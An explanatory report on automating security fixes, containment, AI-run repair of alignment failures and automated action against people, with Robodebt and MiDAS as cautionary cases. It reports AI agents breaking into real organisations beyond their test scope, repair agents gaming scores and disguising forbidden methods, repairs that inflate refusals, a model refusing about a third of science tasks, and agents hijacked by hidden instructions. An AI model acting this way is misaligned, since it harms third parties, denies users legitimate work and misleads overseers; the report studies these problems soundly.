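Google DeepMind announced a repair agent called CodeMender in October 2025. By then it had submitted 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (2025). People see a patch only after automatic checks suggest that it fixes the underlying problem and doesn't break anything else, according to SecurityBrief. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the launch that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google now sells CodeMender to businesses as a managed service, as Infosecurity Magazine's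 *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports. OpenAI's Aardvark, also announced in October 2025, likewise proposes patches for a person to review.

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The customer decides whether an unreviewed patch is riskier than an open flaw, which seems reasonable as long as the customer has the staff to test the patch.

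The DARPA finalists have also continued their work, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. DARPA paid them a further $830,000 in prizes for this work, so the results go beyond the laboratory, but the number of flaws found doesn't show how many machines became safer.

### Project Glasswing: Anthropic's figures and outside checks

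The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, mostly in their own software. Outsiders can't check this claim, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

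Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. A dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

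About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside review.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared these totals with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He found only 217 entries marked as fixed, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since his previous check in September. The ledger and the dashboard count fixes differently, but both numbers are small compared with 5,000 reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the company had to lower three of its totals in November because of duplicates.

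Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures. The ledger only partly addresses these complaints. Until the private disclosure period ends, it shows a cryptographic fingerprint in place of each flaw's details. People can use the fingerprint later to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the details, but they can't check the details now.

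#### What happened at curl

The curl project offers a closer look at what such reports contain. Its software transfers data over the internet, and many other programs rely on it. In early November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's scanning service, which it had asked to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what he and the other maintainers made of them:

- Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
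- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs with no security consequences.
- Three weren't bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

An agent allowed to release its own patches could have made curl less safe in the last case. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

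Only 11% of these reports identified vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Both figures could be accurate, because maintainers receive the scanning service's findings without the firms' review, the firms count some flaws that a maintainer would never fix, and curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, which matters a great deal to maintainers deciding what to fix first.

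### Why finding more flaws may not reduce risk

If AI reports more flaws than a project's maintainers can fix, they will know about more flaws but may take longer to fix the dangerous ones. Suppose the maintainers can fix 20 flaws a month and receive 15 reports, so they keep up easily. If AI raises the number of reports to 60 a month and they still fix only 20, 240 reports will be waiting after six months. A new report will then wait a year unless somebody recognises that it is urgent.

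By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. A patch took two weeks on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's competition, where patches did not need a volunteer's approval. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause that Stenberg (2026) called a "summer of bliss". Not all the reports were trivial, though. In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix one significant flaw and 21 lesser ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

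Organisations that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used an older model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This is another company figure, but it is plausible that these organisations are faster because they both find the flaw and decide on the fix. Extra money could help open-source projects. The Atlantic Council notes that seven AI and technology companies provided $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with vulnerability reports.

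Most flaws also never hurt anyone. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued by mid-November, only about 200, or one in 500, were on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The list covers only known attacks, so the true share is higher, but patching a few hundred flaws at random would still do little. In August, the podcast *Open Source Security* (2026) discussed VulnCheck's finding that the number of exploited vulnerabilities wasn't growing each year, although the number catalogued was rising sharply. An agent that could reliably identify the flaws attackers will use would be more useful than one that finds ten times as many flaws.

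Releasing a patch can increase the danger until people install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. Google's security researchers reported in November that at least one criminal or spying operation had fully automated the process of turning a new patch into a working attack.

### The slow last step

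Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 update and more than 5,100 over the year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Companies with thousands of Windows machines can't study each fix, but installing every fix immediately is also risky. In April, an update for Windows Server could make domain controllers, which check users' passwords across an organisation, restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft issued corrections on 19 April. Waiting a week to install the update would have avoided the problem but left the other flaws open.

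Sometimes the hard part of repairing a vulnerability is finding every copy of the software. In November, researchers disclosed a flaw in the program that runs Java applications. The program isn't in the list of components that scanning tools normally check, and according to Hackaday, administrators have to replace it everywhere it is installed, including in packaged copies of applications. Until then, they can switch off the vulnerable feature with a single setting. Changing the setting takes much less work than a full update and is easy to reverse, so it is a good candidate for automation.

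Infrastructure operators have the most trouble patching because they often run old, customised equipment on which they can't easily test a patch, or can't install one at all. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators. Other operators didn't understand how the technology would work on their equipment, thought their own staff were sufficient, or couldn't get permission.

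Attackers can exploit a flaw before organisations have patched it. On 9 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, because attackers were already exploiting it. Three days gives an organisation little time to test a patch before installing it, but an automated attack can take much less time than that.

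### Automatic containment

Patching removes a flaw, whereas containment limits what an attacker can do while the flaw remains. Common containment methods are isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account and blocking a connection. Containment can work even when no patch exists, and attacks can begin months before one does. In 2026, suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix.

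Containment is also better suited to automation, because it rarely needs an agent. Isolating a computer is the same action every time, and a fixed rule or a learned classifier can trigger it. Some commercial security products already isolate computers without waiting for an analyst.

In other cases, people make the decision and machines carry it out. In October 2026, a researcher showed that an Indian company, eMudhra, had issued itself eight certificates with keys that anyone could work out. Six of them could have let an attacker impersonate almost any website. Hackaday reports that Google blocked the certificates in its Chrome browser within two hours and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox in under three. Other kinds of software have no such fast way to block certificates and may trust these for much longer.

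A mistaken containment usually causes obvious trouble straight away, while a bad patch may go unnoticed for months.

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | How people would notice | How they would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | One person can't work | The person complains | Reconnect it in minutes |
| Disable an employee's account | One person loses access, perhaps at a bad moment | The person complains | Restore the account in minutes |
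| Isolate a hospital's records server | Staff lose access to patients' records | At once | Reconnect it, but delays in treatment may already have done harm |
| Install a faulty patch on every machine | All of them may fail together, as in the CrowdStrike outage | At once if they crash, much later if data is slowly damaged | Restore the old version, with its flaw, and repair any data |
| Release a wrong fix in open-source code | Everyone who installs it may get a new flaw | Possibly only after an attack | Release another version and wait for people to install it |

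Under the rule for acting without waiting, the share of alarms that must be real depends heavily on the target. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $200 and an hour's delay in a real attack does $20,000 of extra harm, isolating it at once is worthwhile when more than about 1% of alarms are real. If the mistake costs $200,000 for a hospital server and the delay $1 million, at least one alarm in six has to be real. These figures are invented, but an organisation could estimate its own and set a different threshold for each kind of machine.

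An attacker can also trigger containment on purpose. If ten wrong passwords disable an account, anyone who can reach the login page can lock out a hospital's staff by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Limiting how many accounts the software may disable in an hour reduces that danger, but also leaves more accounts open in a real attack.

Even people sometimes act to contain a threat when the evidence is thin. In July 2026, the software company Progress told customers to shut down certain file-sharing servers and disabled the affected accounts itself because of a threat it considered credible. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports no sign of a break-in. The customers temporarily lost a service, and nobody knows whether the shutdown prevented greater harm.

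### Should security agents act without approval?

Much of the enthusiasm for autonomous defence comes from people who sell security. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER magazine that AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to detect an attack and recover from it. He calls for faster patching and for older protections such as dividing networks into separate parts.

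Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an industry opinion piece, goes further and argues that waiting for a person to approve each response has become a weakness. It sets four conditions for letting a machine act: the machine's decisions must account for what a computer is used for and what depends on it, its powers must be limited at first, people must be able to reverse its actions quickly, and they must be able to see why it acted. It also argues that an analyst who approves decisions without understanding them is a liability, which fits the experiments on human supervision.

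Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, makes a broader policy proposal for AI that detects unusual activity in power grids, laboratories and other systems and responds before people know that anything is wrong. He wants independent testing before organisations rely on it. But unusual activity isn't always an attack. For example, a grid operator dealing with a storm may do many unusual things in a few minutes.

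One objection is that the conditions are hardest to meet where fast action would be most valuable. The Computer Weekly article acknowledges that many organisations lack a full list of their machines, especially those in factories and at remote sites. Software can't account for the harm of disconnecting a computer if it has no record that the computer controls a pump.

A defender with wide powers is also an attractive target. In November, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Puppet Enterprise, which companies use to configure large numbers of computers from one place. An agent with permission to change every machine would be just as useful to them. Agents also read emails, logs and web pages that an attacker may have written, and hidden instructions in such text can hijack them. Help Net Security describes a study in which retraining agents on more examples of these attacks made them easier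 to hijack in three out of four tests.

These objections are much weaker against containment with fixed limits than against repair. Isolating ordinary office machines without approval is usually worth the risk, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and undo. Installing an AI-written patch on a power plant's controllers without human review is too risky, at least while so many patches that pass automatic tests turn out to be wrong. As a middle option, an agent could install patches in stages, starting with unimportant machines.

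### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

During tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope and broke into real organisations' systems. In July, agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. The same month, an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

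Simonovich calls these incidents near-misses for infrastructure. Nobody had told the models to attack those companies; the models broke in while pursuing another goal. The tests involved hacking tasks, so they can't show how often an agent with a defensive job would overstep. But a defensive agent wouldn't need to break in, because its owner would already have given it passwords and permission to change working systems.

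The network must block an agent's commands to any machine the agent isn't allowed to touch, and the agent must not be able to change that restriction. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because it wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions has the same weakness.

The owner can also divide the work. An agent that searches code for flaws needs no access to working systems. An agent that writes patches can submit them without being able to release them, and the software that isolates computers doesn't need permission to edit anything.

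If the owner measures a repair agent's success by whether an alarm stops, the agent can succeed by switching off the alarm. Some of the patches in Zhang and colleagues' tests did something similar but milder, suppressing a crash without fixing its cause. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, should check that the original attack no longer works and that the monitoring still does.

An agent that traces an attack may find that it comes from somebody else's hacked computer. The agent should stop there and tell a person, because its owner's permission doesn't cover other people's machines.

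## AI systems that correct failures in other AI systems

Developers can respond to failures in an AI model much as they respond to software flaws. They can contain a failure by blocking dangerous requests and answers while the model is in use, or repair it by training the model to behave differently. Blocking takes a fraction of a second and usually relies on a learned classifier that triggers a fixed action. Repair takes hours or longer, and AI agents have recently begun to choose the repair method themselves.

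### Blocking dangerous requests and answers

A run-time classifier checks a model's conversations as they happen. It estimates how likely the user's request is to involve something forbidden, such as making a chemical weapon, and stops the exchange if the estimate passes a threshold. It also checks the answer while the model is writing it, because a harmless-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer.

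Anthropic has published figures for two generations of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes using one classifier for requests and another for answers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures with a two-stage system that reads each answer together with the request. The first stage checks every exchange, using very little computing and reusing numbers the model has already calculated while writing. A larger classifier then examines only the suspicious exchanges, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. It needed a fortieth of the computing used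 by the team's single-stage version, which had needed about 50% more than the 2025 design. If the 2025 overhead is a fair starting point, the new system adds roughly 1%.

The amount of harmful content the classifiers stop is harder to measure. Anthropic had people try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a serious failure when one method worked on more than five of the questions. The 2025 design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the single-stage replacement had two in 226,000. At the 2025 design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the improvement could be due to chance. An early two-stage version provides better evidence of improvement, with five serious failures in 569,000 attempts compared with about 11 expected at the 2025 design's rate.

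In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the main test programme had found one for the early two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. These are the developer's own figures, and attackers will keep trying new methods.

Most flags may still be false alarms. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges in a day and 100 of them are dangerous. If the system flags 0.05% of exchanges, that is 5,000 flags, and at least 98% of them are wrong. This can be acceptable, because a wrongly refused user usually loses little, while nobody can take back a dangerous answer.

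False alarms do more harm to people whose work resembles the forbidden topics. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The refusal rate can be low across all users but high among biologists. Fable 5 handed the flagged tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. After a false alarm, handing off a task does less harm than refusing it outright.

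### Repairing a named failure

Blocking leaves the model itself unchanged, and it suits forbidden topics better than bad habits such as flattery, which can appear in any conversation. Changing a habit usually means training the model further. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that did this for several failures with little human help. The most detailed test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They did the work at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme, using Anthropic's models as the repairers. An alignment failure is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend, and the study covered ten:

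| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
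| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

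1. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a description of it.
2. A monitoring program, also running Opus 4.8, read the agent's code. It rejected any method that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.
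5. The agent used the scores to choose its next method.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated:

share of gap closed = (score after repair − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root, so one weak result lowers the combined score sharply. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero.

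The best repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, with sycophancy at the low end. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark held out from the agents' search. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to try to provoke the bad behaviour, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters.

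#### Damage to other abilities

A repair can make a model worse at other things, so every method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The researchers rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's score. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass.

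Anthropic writes in its summary that the repairs worked "without degrading capabilities", but the claims in the paper are more cautious. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. Users would notice such a loss, though a developer might accept it to fix a serious failure.

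### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method for each of the seven failures beat the best human idea, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

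The paper doesn't treat this as a direct contest between the people and the agents, mainly because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents made about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the paper reports the best one.

Choosing the best of many attempts also exaggerates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field either.

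For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so a developer who could pick the best proposal would have gained much less from the agents than these figures suggest.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so people may contribute more by designing good tests than by suggesting repairs.

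### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was on controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was on detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

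The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The researchers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, the agents added qualifications instead of trying something new, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

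A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. Two papers are a very small sample, newer models may do better, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Anthropic has roughly the opposite interest. However, the grades were low enough that a moderate bias wouldn't have changed the verdict.

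Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain why it succeeded in one and failed in the other. The clearest difference is that the repair agents received a score after every attempt, while the other agents had to decide what counted as good evidence and when to give up on an idea. Someone investigating a new kind of AI failure would have to make the same decisions before there was any benchmark to improve on.

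AI systems are therefore better placed to correct a failure that has been identified and can be measured reliably. Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized", and the revised title describes the result better.

### Repairing the measure instead of the fault

A benchmark tests only a sample of a model's behaviour, so training can raise the score while leaving most of the fault in place. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best repair closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

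Agents can also raise a model's jailbreak score by training it to refuse more often, which makes it less useful. On one benchmark, the repairs that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the repairs they accepted. One rejected repair left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without a test for refusals, the agents' ranking would have favoured such repairs.

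Using several benchmarks helps more with some failures than with others. The winning deception repair closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but it improved the model's Petri score, which runs from 1 (best behaviour) to 10 (worst), only from 7.5 to 5.7. That is about 28% of the possible improvement, and a mid-ranked repair did just as well. By contrast, the winning prompt injection repair improved the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception benchmarks may have missed much of the fault, although the model may also have been too small to do much better.

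Good training examples can make a superficial repair less likely. For example, a model trained to resist false statements might learn to contradict everything. The winning method for correcting deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one.

Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found that they did so in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden method, but none of these attempts became a reported repair. In an earlier Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents gamed their score in ways the researchers hadn't expected.

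The agents' work is hard to review. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed code changes. Researchers who looked through them often came away with a wrong impression.

### When the checker resembles the repairer

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that a monitor detected, and the final monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Another Claude model ran the Petri audits and judged the results. Similar models tend to make similar errors, so if one Claude model misses a flaw in its own repair, the others may miss it too.

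Suppose a repairer leaves a hidden fault in 10% of its repairs and a checker misses 10% of hidden faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of repairs pass with a fault. But if both overlook the same things, and the checker therefore misses 80% of the faults the repairer leaves, 8% of repairs pass with a fault. The checker could still catch 90% of the faults in a test that used other kinds.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors in alignment research done by AI agents could leave developers confident in an unsafe model, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. In research that people find hard to judge, agents with the same training may make the same mistake in many separate studies, which then appear to confirm one another. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share biases.

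Chen and colleagues consider their own task safer because repairs are evaluated on benchmarks chosen in advance. This removes some human judgement, but people still chose the benchmarks, after inspecting roughly 25 examples and 25 answers for each.

A held-out test can show that a repair works on questions other than those used to find it, but not that it covers situations nobody thought to test. The test also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between repairs. In the main experiments, the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which method to audit, so the Petri audit was the better final test.

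Audits can also miss rare faults. In later experiments on larger models, each audit consisted of 548 conversations. If a fault appeared in one such conversation in 10,000, the audit would have only about a 5% chance of finding it. Seeing no failures in 548 conversations is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 180.

An independent check is most useful when it could fail in different ways from the repairer. A developer could use fixed rules where a correct answer is easy to define, an auditor built on another company's model, and specialists who write new tests after the repair is finished. Another team could repeat the training from the written description. None of these guarantees independence. Models from different companies, for example, can share errors. The developer should run the checks again after any further training, because Chen and colleagues didn't test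 whether the repairs survive it.

### Can repair keep pace with new models?

The best reply to these doubts is that automated repair may be the only kind fast enough. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that AI models already help build their successors and raises the question of how alignment research can keep up. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and could keep testing methods overnight. If developers find faults faster than people can repair them, refusing to use agents would leave more faults in place.

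Early evidence also suggests that a weaker model can help repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But Sonnet optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the score covered only ten kinds of failure.

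Proposing repairs quickly helps less when testing them is slow. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test takes three days, an agent that proposes a repair every half hour will spend most of its time waiting, unless the developer can pay to run many tests at once. Safety could then improve more slowly than AI abilities, which are often easier to measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to improve the tests. This could help, but people would still need a way to check the new tests.

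The argument about pace is therefore a good reason to let agents search for repairs without asking permission for each attempt, since a failed experiment on a copy of a model does little harm and the developer can delete the copy. The argument is a much weaker reason to let agents release a repaired model to the public, because a release can wait for an independent check and a hidden fault would reach every user at once.

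## Automated action against people: authority, appeal and responsibility

Actions against people are often harder to undo than a trading halt or a failed experiment on an AI model. If software wrongly accuses someone of benefit fraud and the state takes part of their wages, they may lose their home before an official corrects the record, and a refund won't get it back. People can also reasonably demand things, such as an explanation, that don't apply to a market or a power line.

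Anyone who automates an action against people needs a lawful basis as well as a reliable trigger. The people affected need notice, reasons specific enough to dispute, and an appeal that somebody decides before the harm becomes hard to undo. Somebody also has to be responsible for mistakes, with the power to stop the system and a duty to put things right. If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, a right to appeal against a debt doesn't help much if the agency won't explain how it calculated the amount.

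### Robodebt: debts based on an average

Many Australian benefits depend on how much the recipient earns each fortnight. In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had declared too little income and recover what it had overpaid them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes roughly this process:

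1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared to the Department of Human Services.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
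4. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the software recorded a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed a benefit for the other half. The Robodebt software would spread the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat the student as having earned A$500 in each. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the student would appear to owe A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$2,600, despite having received the right amount. These benefit rates are invented, but Robodebt made the same error. Australian law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, so an average could prove a debt only if the person's income had been steady.

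The department had compared the same records for years. Before Robodebt, staff used differences between them to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department treated the differences themselves as proof of a debt.

The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

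Many people never responded, sometimes because the letter had gone to an old address. Only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 trials, so the department could have expected to use averaging in most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them.

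The earlier rule for acting without waiting would have counted strongly against this design. When a debt is already several years old, taking another month to check it first does almost no harm.

#### Five years from warning to halt

The government had many chances to stop.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | Cabinet approves the scheme in 2015 without changing the law |
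| December 2016 to January 2017 | News media report many wrong debts and a suicide | Ministers defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concludes that the department can't use averaging in this way | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches a similar conclusion | In November the government stops raising debts on this evidence alone |

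Appeals didn't stop it either. Members of an administrative tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone didn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the same method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, it later agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. The Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

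### MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated an even more serious action, deciding that people had committed fraud. Its computer system, MiDAS, did this without any human oversight, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, reports that the state's penalty was 400% of the overpayment, compared with 15% under federal law, so a person overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000. The state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

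It is less clear what went wrong inside MiDAS than inside Robodebt. According to Government Technology, officials refused to explain the false accusations and would neither confirm nor deny a problem with moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. People who sued also described a faulty procedure, as a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). They alleged that when the software found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if no answer arrived within ten days. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither a discrepancy nor an unread message is good evidence of one.

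MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. State officials later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Later batches had a lower error rate, and by May 2017 the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had checked that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93% figure therefore doesn't apply to all of the agency's fraud findings, but even the lower rate is indefensible for a system that seizes people's wages.

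WKAR (2017) reports that the completed review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of these cases. If it had corrected only the penalties that people appealed, all of these would have stood.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automated fraud detection in August 2015, nearly two years after it began, a spokeswoman told Northern Express. The agency took another two years to finish the review and begin refunding more than $20.8 million. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud* (2017) confirms that it also delayed collecting money while an appeal was pending. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by the false findings could sue the state for damages.

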